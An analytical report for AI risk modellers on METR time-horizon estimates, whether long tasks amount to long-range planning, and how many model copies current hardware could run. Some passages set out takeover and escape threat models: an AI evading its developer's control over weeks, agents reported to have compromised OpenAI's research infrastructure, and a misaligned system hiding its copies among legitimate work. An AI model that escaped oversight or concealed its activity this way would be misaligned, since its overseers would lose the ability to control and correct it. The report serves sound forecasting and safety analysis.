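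By then METR was running short of hard tasks. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task suite behind that estimate, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do.

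New, harder tasks with checkable answers let METR measure time horizons again. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours (roughly three and a half eight-hour days) for public models, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the old suite's problem with long tasks remains.

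The February and November figures don't fit a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, 12 hours in February would have become about 68 by November. The November figure is 27 hours, which implies a doubling time of nearly eight months. Most likely, either the two suites give different estimates for the same model or the February estimate was too high, which its confidence interval easily allows. A modeller should take the level and the doubling time from the same suite.

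### How wrong the estimates could be

The choice of tasks probably matters most. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR (2026) also found that leaving out publicly available tasks cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about seven, mostly because of a handful of AI-research tasks at which that model was unusually good.

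Human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The tasks labeled as longest are probably shorter than their labels, because overestimated tasks are more likely to rank near the top. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models. One rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

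*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, identifies an error in the other direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which makes a task look shorter than it is if slower people tend to give up. Counting the failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

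The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. That makes sense, because multiplying every task's length by the same number shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. An error changes the doubling time only if it grows or shrinks with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by having more skilled people attempt the harder tasks, but could not test this without more data from METR.

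Nguyen and Fithian instead questioned the shape of the curve, which depends on METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They dropped this assumption and fitted a flexible curve, called a spline, to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They also used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that infers the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate from who got what right. Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR-style curves on all 12 measures they tried.

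Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A model whose horizon goes from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. This hardly affects the horizons of current models, which are far above that range. It matters more for the historical trend, because models crossed that range between 2023 and early 2025, and some of the growth in that period may have required little improvement in the models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the trend is exponential.

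### Extrapolating to a year of work

Risk models often depend on when AI could do a task that would take a person months or years. A work year of 2,000 hours (50 forty-hour weeks) is 74 times as long as the 27-hour horizon, so the horizon would have to double about 6.2 times to reach it. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 22 months, until autumn 2028. In *AI 2027*, agents do years of work at 80% reliability by March 2027, about a year and a half before this trend reaches one-year tasks at 50% reliability.

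| Change to the calculation | Months from November 2026 to a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Today's horizon is really 62 hours (2.3 times longer) | 18 |
| Today's horizon is really 12 hours (2.3 times shorter) | 27 |
| The doubling time is 10% longer | 25 |
| The horizon doubles every seven months, as it did on average from 2019 to 2025 | 43 |
| The task needs 80% reliability, and the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% one | 34 |

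Large errors in estimating today's horizon have little effect on the date because the horizon is growing so fast. A tenfold overestimate would delay the date by only a year. A lasting change in the pace of growth would matter much more, and past data can't rule one out. METR found that an exponential fitted its results up to March 2025 far better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that four reasonable models fit the later data about equally well and give very different forecasts.

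*METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR expanded its task suite, estimated that the length of task AI can complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a sizable share of spending on computing. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, since doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

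An earlier forecast slightly supports extrapolating over short periods. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By March the result for Opus 4.6 had convinced her that she had been much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median, although it comes from different tasks. Her forecast covered fewer than three doublings from the horizon then, which was five hours, whereas getting from 27 hours to a work year would take more than six.

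The extrapolation also assumes that difficulty keeps rising with length in the same way. The old suite contained nothing longer than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect longer tasks to continue the pattern. Difficulty could level off again over some range of lengths, which models would get through quickly, or it could rise steeply and models would stall. Testing this with year-long tasks would be hard, because METR would need to pay several people to spend a year each on the same task, and few year-long projects are done by one person.

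Even if all of this holds, the result applies to well-specified software tasks with checkable answers. It does not necessarily apply to the judgment tasks on which METR found models weaker, or to companies' everyday work, where *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds far shorter horizons.

### A constant chance of failure

An agent that fails half the time is of little use for a job that has to go right. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert the 50% horizon into horizons at higher success rates. Suppose that a single serious error ruins a task, and that the chance of making one is the same in every minute of it, with minutes measured in human time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance with a half-life. If T50 is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

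p = 2^(−t/T50).

An agent with a T50 of 27 hours would complete a 54-hour task a quarter of the time. The task length it can complete with probability p is T50 × log₂(1/p), so its 80% horizon is 27 × 0.322 hours, or about 8.7 hours. Its 99% horizon is 27 × 0.0145 hours, or about 23 minutes.

Ord's formula has no adjustable slope, so it can be tested against METR's 80% horizons. The figures below for the two older models come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of LessWrong posts, and those for Opus 4.6 come from METR's analysis of its own modelling choices.

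| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | 80% horizon from METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | A little over 1 h |

The model's predictions are too optimistic in all three cases, by a factor of more than three for Opus 4.6. But METR estimates its 80% horizons from a fitted curve rather than measuring them directly. METR (2026) explains that this curve has too few parameters to fit the top and the bottom separately. If an AI gets better at very long tasks, the curve flattens and the 80% horizon can fall, even if the AI has not become worse at any task.

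Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. METR refitted the curve for Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours from the new 50% horizon, so the refit removed most of the discrepancy. Modellers may still have reason to count those failures, because an agent that sometimes fails a five-minute task will sometimes fail a longer task that includes it.

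Ord's model could also be right about each task but wrong about the average, because tasks differ. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 100 hours on half of all tasks and 10 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is 26 hours, from which Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 8.4 hours. The true 80% horizon is 6.4 hours, because the agent often fails early on the harder half. At 160 hours, the formula instead underestimates success. It predicts a 1.4% chance, but the agent succeeds about 16% of the time, nearly always on the easier half. GPT-5 always passed a third of the tasks it was tested on and always failed another third, which suggests that real tasks differ a great deal.

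Horizon data alone can't show which explanation is right, because they compare short tasks with long ones, while Ord's assumption is about what happens during a single task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that it is an empirical question whether the early part of a long task resembles the early part of a short one. METR tried a version of Ord's curve with one extra parameter, which lets the failure rate rise or fall during the task. This version predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the logistic curve did.

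The choice of curve makes a large difference away from the 50% point. The table applies both curves to a model with a 27-hour horizon. The slope of 0.6 is close to what METR's figures imply for Opus 4.6, but newer models may have a different slope.

| Length of task | Chance of success, constant failure rate | Chance of success, logistic curve with β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 minutes | 99% | 93% |
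| 8.7 hours | 80% | 66% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours (a week) | 36% | 44% |
| 160 hours (four weeks) | 1.6% | 26% |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | Practically zero | 7% |

The gap is even wider at 99% reliability, where the logistic curve gives a horizon of 46 seconds instead of 23 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar rate to the horizons it does publish.

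The lower rows matter more for misuse, because an attacker may need only one success. An attacker who can send agents against 20 separate targets, each a 160-hour job, would have about a 28% chance of at least one success under the constant failure rate, and would be almost certain to succeed under the logistic curve. Both figures assume independent outcomes, but Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of the same model on the same task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. An attacker would therefore gain less from trying one target 20 times than from trying 20 targets that require different skills.

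## Judging whether long tasks amount to long-range planning

Treating a 160-hour attack like a 160-hour programming task assumes that both are hard for the same reasons. The attacks in risk models are usually messier than programming tasks, and their length is only part of what makes them difficult. An AI system that tries to escape its developer's control, or a group that uses AI to take over a government, must pursue one aim for weeks while other people try to find out what is happening and stop it.

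### What planning requires besides length

A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so a plan that lasts weeks has to continue across many sessions. Each new session starts with no memory of earlier ones unless the model receives saved notes. The notes have to record the agent's goal and the reasons for it, and the agent has to pursue exactly that goal in the next session.

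The agent must also act on incomplete information. An intruder in a company's network doesn't know whether the security team has noticed, and trying to find out may attract attention. Unlike a software bug, which stays where it is while a programmer looks for it, some of the people involved will resist the agent. For example, a security team that suspects an intruder changes the passwords.

Finally, the agent must recover from setbacks that take a long time to show. A programmer usually gets an error message within seconds, but someone who bribes the wrong official may learn of the mistake a month later, when several other steps already depend on it.

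METR's tasks contain little of this by design, because METR makes them self-contained and well specified to be fair to both humans and agents. The testing schedule also rules out slow feedback, such as waiting a week for a reply. An agent makes about a thousand runs across the task suite, which METR says would take around a day if nothing broke.

The table gives a test for each part of planning. The last column lists evidence that people often offer instead.

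| Part of planning | Evidence bears on it if... | Evidence that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an aim across sessions | The work outlasts one session and nobody restates the aim | One long session, or a person who gives new instructions every morning |
| Acting on incomplete information | Important facts are missing, and the agent must choose whether to investigate, guess or wait | A hard problem that comes with all the necessary material |
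| Dealing with people who resist | Someone notices what the agent does and changes tactics in response | A fixed obstacle, such as a locked file |
| Recovering from setbacks with slow feedback | A mistake comes to light only after days or weeks, when undoing it is costly | A failed test that the agent can rerun at once |

Two more checks apply to every row. First, the result has to depend on the ability in question. An agent can do well in a simulated negotiation, for example, because the other side would have given way anyway. Second, the modeller has to find out how much people helped the agent. If a person noticed a setback and told the agent to change course, the result shows what the person and the agent can do together. That may be enough for a model of misuse, but not for one in which AI acts against human wishes.

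An AI system may also be able to pursue an aim for months without wanting anything that far ahead. A guest on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, argues that developers may train AI systems by reinforcement learning on tasks lasting a week or a month at most. Such training would probably produce a system that does whatever gets it a high score by the end of the week. To want to take over the world as a means to some further end, a system would need a much longer-term goal. The guest accepts that deceptive habits learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, and knows of no argument that rules this out. The argument about short training tasks makes one route to a takeover less likely, but it doesn't show that AI systems will be unable to pursue long-term goals, because an agent with no lasting goal of its own can still follow one written in its instructions.

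### Cotra's argument that long projects are short ones combined

In March 2026 Cotra argued that agents may not need a very long time horizon to carry out very long projects. She starts from how people divide work. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each action depends on all the ones before it. A day's work, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to split, but the parts keep affecting one another. A month-long project divides fairly well, and a project that takes several years of labour should nearly always be divided.

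On this view, very few tasks are year-long in the way that fixing a simple bug is hour-long. Cotra compares most large software projects to a school mathematics test with 100 questions, which is a series of 100 separate 30-second tasks. Working on a single mathematical conjecture for a year may be an exception. If that is right, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would divide up the work, others would do the pieces, and all of them would keep records good enough that no agent had to understand the whole project.

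The word "consistently" matters because a 2,000-hour project contains 25 pieces of 80 hours each. The table shows the chance of completing all 25, assuming the pieces succeed or fail independently.

| Chance of completing one piece | All 25 succeed at the first try | All 25 succeed, with up to three tries at each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Practically zero | 4% |
| 80% | 0.4% | 82% |
| 90% | 7% | 98% |
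| 99% | 78% | Practically certain |

An agent that completes 80% of its pieces would almost never finish the project without retries and would usually finish it with them. Retries help only if somebody notices the failure, so the argument is strongest when failures are easy to recognize. The last column is also too optimistic, because repeated attempts by the same model at the same task tend to have the same result.

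Cotra thinks the scheme probably won't fully work, because even on projects that track every goal in writing, people benefit a lot from an intuitive sense of the bigger picture that the records don't capture. It might take two months just to divide a six-month project precisely enough for workers without that sense to complete it. But she notes that agents are cheaper and far more patient than people, so they could do much more documentation and tracking than a human team would. She thinks the approach might work surprisingly well for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

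Her doubt implies a delay of about seven months if an agent must be able to divide the project as well as complete the pieces. Two months is about 330 working hours. If the 50% horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches 80 hours in under six months and 330 hours in about 13. The true delay is probably longer, because deciding how to divide a project takes judgment, and models are weaker at judgment tasks.

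One of Cotra's colleagues proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the time one person would need. If team time is the better measure of difficulty, the usual time horizon should grow faster than exponentially once tasks are long enough to divide. Cotra thought this might start at about the time she was writing, and guessed that agents would have a horizon of over 100 hours on software tasks like METR's by the end of 2026. In November METR reported a much shorter horizon of 27 hours, which counts somewhat against the idea, but it had changed its tasks by then, so the two figures aren't fully comparable.

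The argument has a deeper problem when an opponent is working against the task. A manager can divide a software project in advance because finished pieces remain usable. In a struggle with a security service, the second month's work depends on what the service does in the first, and a piece completed in week one may be worthless by week three. Agents could still plan a week at a time, but somebody would have to keep revising the whole plan, which splitting the task was supposed to make unnecessary.

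### A compiler, a browser and a shop

By the time Cotra wrote, agents had produced a C compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run) and a web browser, and had ported a very large game to a new platform. Cotra estimates that people working alone would have needed many weeks or months for such projects. The results were imperfect, but better than most people expected and than a simple reading of the agents' time horizons suggested.

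All of these projects had unusually exact specifications. An international standard defines the C language, and anyone can check a new compiler by giving the same program to an established one and comparing the results. Published standards define most of what a browser must do, although it must also handle badly written pages. For the game, the original served as the specification. The people who ran the agents chose the aim, and earlier programmers had settled nearly every question about what the finished product should do. The models had also very probably seen the code of open-source compilers and browsers in training.

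By the checklist, these projects are reasonable evidence about the first part of planning, since work of this size almost certainly ran over many sessions. They provide little evidence about the other three parts, because the relevant facts were available, nobody was trying to make the compiler fail, and most mistakes showed up as soon as the agent ran a test.

Agents seem to manage much longer tasks when the specifications are exact. In March, Cotra put their horizon on such tasks at more than a hundred hours, at least eight times the best estimate of 12 hours for agents of about the same ability on METR's less exactly specified tasks. A modeller who uses the compiler as evidence about planning should therefore ask whether the harmful project has anything like a standard to follow and an existing product to check against. Copying a known piece of malicious software might, but persuading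 an army to change sides does not.

Running a business is a smaller project than writing a compiler, but it tests more items on the checklist. In 2025 Anthropic had a Claude model, called Claudius, run a small shop. It did badly, and its mistakes included selling heavy metals at a loss. According to *AI #123*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, the main problem was that single mistakes could be very costly and customers tried to exploit Claudius, which did far too little to guard against them. Mowshowitz largely blames the set-up, which had not prepared Claudius for hostile customers. Despite the losses, Anthropic concluded that AI middle managers were plausibly on the horizon.

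The model is now old, so its losses don't show what agents can do in December 2026. The experiment is still a useful template for a test because the customers were real people with their own aims, and they could learn from one another which tricks worked on the shopkeeper. A simulated shop is cheaper to run and easier to repeat, but simulated customers usually resist only in ways the designer thought of.

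In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used to run training environments, then restored it with significant additional restrictions. This accident is good evidence that agents can get past technical barriers. It is much weaker evidence that they can overcome human resistance, because the decisive test would have been what they did after people started to respond, and OpenAI cut that short by shutting down the service.

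### How agents do on real work at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published figures on how often agents succeed at everyday research, which is messier than writing a compiler. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes the November figures. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed without anyone stepping in rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

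OpenAI's method is quite different from METR's timed tests. According to its September post, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded at what researchers asked, and sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which is sensible for measuring success but probably removes many of the tasks that depend most on judgment, such as deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing.

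According to the same post, more than half of agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before it appeared involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced. That share is hard to interpret, since a one-page plan can guide a month of coding, but the interventions are direct evidence that people were supplying part of what the checklist covers.

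Fitting METR's curve to the November success rates gives rough time horizons. The calculation below assigns the two groups of tasks lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and finds the curve that passes through both success rates.

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's success rates | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

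The 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Both 80% figures are shaky because they extend a curve through two points to tasks much shorter than either. The growth rate is also uncertain because, as The Rundown AI notes, the mix of tasks changed. The improvement could come partly from researchers learning what to delegate. The growth rate could also be an underestimate, if researchers trusted better agents with harder work of the same length.

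Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, also finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI is automating some components of the work, but humans remain involved. Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon is also one of the two sources for the most forceful recent criticism of benchmark-based forecasts.

### Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work

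Naam published that attack in November 2026. He argues that forecasters had to rely on benchmarks when there were no data from real work, and that they should change their views now that such data exist. Benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark as a success or failure, which favours clear-cut work over the messier work that most people mostly do.

Naam estimates each model's time horizon on METR's tasks from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model. He then divides that estimate by the horizon that OpenAI or Google found in its own work. The table gives his ratios at 80% success.

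| Benchmark-based figure | Times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon | Times longer than Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the same model, from its ECI score | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Estimate for the best model on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the ratios in the last row gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes that METR's curve implies for October. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. The small rise from 13 to 16 minutes since March fits that finding.

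ErnestScribbler found that errors in METR's human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3, but such errors cannot explain ratios this large. Naam addresses three other objections: that ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some tasks in the real-work data may be impossible.

The objection to ECI is strong. METR's 27 hours is the 50% horizon of the best public models, whereas Naam's reconstruction gives the best model almost the same horizon at 80%, a much higher standard. If the slope of METR's curve is still about 0.6, as METR's figures implied for Claude Opus 4.6, a 27-hour horizon at 50% corresponds to only 2.7 hours at 80%. That is about 13 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, rather than 133 times. The slope may have changed, and unreleased models may do better than public ones, but much of the largest ratio seems to come from the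 conversion rather than from any difference between benchmarks and real work.

If Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI and Google, that could help to explain the last row of the table, which compares the best model from any company with what OpenAI and Google found internally. It cannot explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because each compares a model's estimated horizon with the same model's horizon at work. Anyone objecting to those ratios would have to argue that Anthropic's models lose less of their ability between the benchmark and real work, which nobody outside the company can check. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and he calls on it to do so.

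Anthropic publishes a measure of how much of its AI research and development work Claude leads, but modellers cannot convert it into a time horizon. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

Impossible tasks could badly distort an agent's 80% horizon. Researchers sometimes ask for things nobody could deliver, such as a fix for a fault in someone else's system. If 15% of tasks at every length were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% of all tasks. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours and a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon would fall from 2.7 hours to 16 minutes, even though the agent was no less capable. Its 50% horizon would fall less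 sharply, to about 15 hours.

Impossible tasks are unlikely to be the whole explanation, however. The same curve predicts that an agent would complete 79% of the tasks in OpenAI's two-to-four-hour group and 72% of those in the four-to-eight-hour group, but the actual figures were 46% and 35%. Impossible tasks could close that gap only if they made up 42% of the shorter group and 51% of the longer one, which is hard to believe.

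For this reason the 50% horizon is a better basis for comparison. METR's figure is 27 hours, about 12 times the roughly 2.2 hours at OpenAI. Part of this gap may arise because estimates of how long a task would take an OpenAI researcher assume someone who already knows the code, while METR times newcomers. If a newcomer would need three times as long, the gap shrinks to a factor of four. The rest probably reflects real difficulties, such as vague instructions and results that a program can't check. METR also finds that agents do substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole instead of with an automatic test.

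A twelvefold gap matters less to a forecast than a difference in growth rates. If real-work horizons doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's do, they would trail METR's by about 13 months. If they keep doubling every five months, agents will reach a 2,000-hour horizon on work like OpenAI's in late 2030, about two years later than on METR's tasks. Extrapolating the 80% horizon the same way would delay the date by about another 16 years, which mainly shows that two data points are too few to extrapolate from.

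## Calculating how many copies could run

The third assumption, that millions of copies will run at once, depends mostly on hardware, so a modeller can check it with simple arithmetic. But the inputs are uncertain enough to change the answer more than a hundredfold.

### Why training hardware can run so many copies

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces of about three quarters of a word. The model is made up of numbers called parameters, and processing one token takes roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter the token uses. Training takes about three times as many operations per token, because the hardware must also work out how to adjust the parameters. Training on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about as much computing as writing 60 trillion, which would take one copy 19,000 years at 100 tokens a second. Developers finish training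 in months by using huge numbers of chips, which can run copies of the model once training ends.

Karnofsky worked out how many in a footnote to his essay on Cold Takes, his blog. He assumed that the first human-level system would take 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run:

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 copy-seconds, or about 300 million copy-years.

The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. Hardware that trained the model in a year could run about 300 million copies, and hardware that trained it in three months could run 1.2 billion.

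Both inputs come from Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much computing human-level AI would need by comparing it with biological quantities such as the processing done by a brain. Karnofsky adjusted them to fit a world in which such AI arrives around 2036. His figure for the computing needed to run the AI is a tenth of the report's central estimate. His figure for training is ten times the report's central estimate of the computing available for a training run in 2036, and about the 30th percentile of the range that one of the report's methods gives for the computing needed. He notes that the report's central assumptions would give even more copies.

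Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run one copy has held up well. A model that uses 200 billion parameters per token and writes 100 tokens a second needs 4 × 10^13 operations per second, less than half of his figure. Cotra's central estimate of 10^15 looks too high for current models. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated in 2025, by counting tokens, that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 7 million human workers on tasks that AI can do. Dividing the same computing power by 10^15 gives only about 100,000.

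The training estimate of 10^30 operations now looks too high, because AI already matches experts at some tasks after far less training. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates an H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Even at that theoretical maximum, all of these chips together would have needed more than nine years to do 10^30 operations. If the first human-level system takes 10^28 operations to train, Karnofsky's method gives 3 million copies for a year instead of 300 million. Training that takes less computation could therefore bring the danger sooner, but with fewer copies at first.

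### A formula for current models

A modeller can avoid guessing the training cost by starting from the hardware that a company has:

copies = usable operations per second / (2 × active parameters × tokens per second)

Active parameters are the ones a model uses to process each token. In many current models, they are a small fraction of the total. Usable operations are the number of chips times the theoretical speed of each chip times utilization, the share of that speed the chips reach in practice.

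A million top-end chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, would provide 2 × 10^20 usable operations per second at 20% utilization. A copy with 200 billion active parameters that writes 100 tokens a second needs 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 100 = 4 × 10^13 operations per second. The million chips could therefore run 5 million copies.

Real inputs are harder to find, because the leading companies don't publish the sizes of their models. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, now an old model, had 50 to 300 billion active parameters and ran at 5% to 30% utilization. Speeds vary with how many users share the hardware. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* reports that in test runs, the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro produced 216 tokens a second for a single user on one type of chip, and 40 tokens a second for each of 64 users on a slightly older type. Epoch AI treats 35 tokens a second as the slowest speed users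 will accept.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of these were running. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's computing power to roughly quadruple in 2026, to about 7 million H100-equivalents.

| Hardware | Low: 5% utilization, 300 billion active parameters, 216 tokens/s | Middle: 20%, 200 billion, 100 tokens/s | High: 30%, 50 billion, 35 tokens/s |
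|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.3 million | 17 million | 295 million |
| OpenAI, end of 2026, if its computing power quadrupled | 5 million | 69 million | 1.2 billion |
| All AI chips running at the end of 2025 | 12 million | 158 million | 2.7 billion |

The high figures are more than 200 times the low ones because utilization, model size and speed each contribute a factor of about six. Speed is a choice, since the same hardware can run a few fast copies or many slow ones. The ranges for utilization and model size reflect ignorance about how closed models work.

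### Memory sets a lower limit

The formula leaves out memory. For every token a copy writes, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, along with stored results for all the text the copy is working on. A chip can spend more time waiting for this data than calculating, so Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by operations per second. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* likewise uses memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can fetch data, to count its research agents.

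Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives figures for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model. The rack has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory. The model takes up half a terabyte, and the results it stores for every 8,000 tokens of text take up another 280 megabytes. The rack therefore has room for about 46,000 copies if each is working on 8,000 tokens, about 2,900 if each is working on 128,000, and about 370 if each is working on a million. An agent several hours into a programming project can easily be working on 128,000 tokens of code, notes and error messages.

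Epoch AI estimated how fast all of the world's GB200 and newer GB300 chips, about 3.4 million at the end of 2025, could serve this model. It corrected its theoretical figures using 111 real test runs. The chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, but only 500 million if each request had 128,000 tokens of input. If each copy generates 35 tokens a second, that is enough for 570 million copies in the first case and 14 million in the second.

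The second figure is probably too low for agents, because it assumes that the hardware processes all 128,000 tokens from scratch for each request. An agent continuing a session can reuse most of the stored results from earlier requests. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) collected coding sessions to test chips, and more than 95% of the input in those sessions was reusable. Reuse reduces computation, but the stored results still take up memory.

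The best available count of agents comes from *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026). It starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027, because memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. It converts these shipments into numbers of chips and multiplies by the number of agents each chip could run. The result, which Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarizes, is 33 to 171 million agents at once for the most capable models. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs less hardware per agent, the same chips could run 1.9 billion.

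The formula can be checked against these counts. Chip makers sold roughly 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, they will total about 130 million from 2025 through 2027, enough to run 1.3 billion copies under the middle assumptions. That is close to the count for DeepSeek V4 Pro but eight to 39 times the count for the most capable models. Those models probably have more active parameters than the middle assumptions include, or do more work with long texts, or both.

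As a rule of thumb from this comparison, one agent running a top model needs very roughly one to four H100-equivalents, while one H100-equivalent can run ten or more agents on an efficient open model. OpenAI's hardware at the end of 2026 could therefore run about 2 to 9 million agents of the most capable kind. This makes it reasonable to assume in a risk model that one leading company could run "millions of copies" in late 2026, if it uses all its hardware for them.

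### Who gets the chips

A company that wants to run millions of copies for its own purposes has to take chips from other uses. In 2025 OpenAI divided its computing about equally between research and serving customers. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the world's capacity to serve a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand, by rough indicators, was growing about tenfold. Chip supply was tight, and the price of renting chips had risen about 30% that year. Quilici and colleagues report that long agent sessions, which need the most memory, now dominate the traffic.

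How much this lowers the count depends on who controls the copies. A government could order a company to drop its customers for a month. The company's managers could also decide to drop them, but the company would lose revenue and people would notice. An AI system acting against its developer's wishes would have to hide its copies among legitimate work, so its share might be a few percent of the fleet.

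Outsiders have to pay for hardware. Suppose a criminal group has a copy of a model's parameters and $1 million to rent H100s at $2.50 an hour each. By the rule of thumb above, it could run about 35,000 copies of an efficient open model for a week, or between 600 and 3,100 copies of one of the best models if it had stolen the parameters. Running a million copies of the stolen model for a week would cost between $300 million and $1.7 billion, so a risk model in which a small group runs millions of copies is incomplete without an explanation of where the hardware comes from.

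### Why the count is growing

The simplest reason the number of possible copies could grow is that new data centers add computing capacity. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Capacity to run agents may be growing faster than raw computing power because newer chips have better memory and connections. Li found that inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in one year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

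This pace may not last. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, growth in total capacity will eventually slow to the same rate. Growth also depends on spending on AI chips and data centers, which was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI doubts that this spending can keep growing rapidly for long unless AI speeds up the whole economy.

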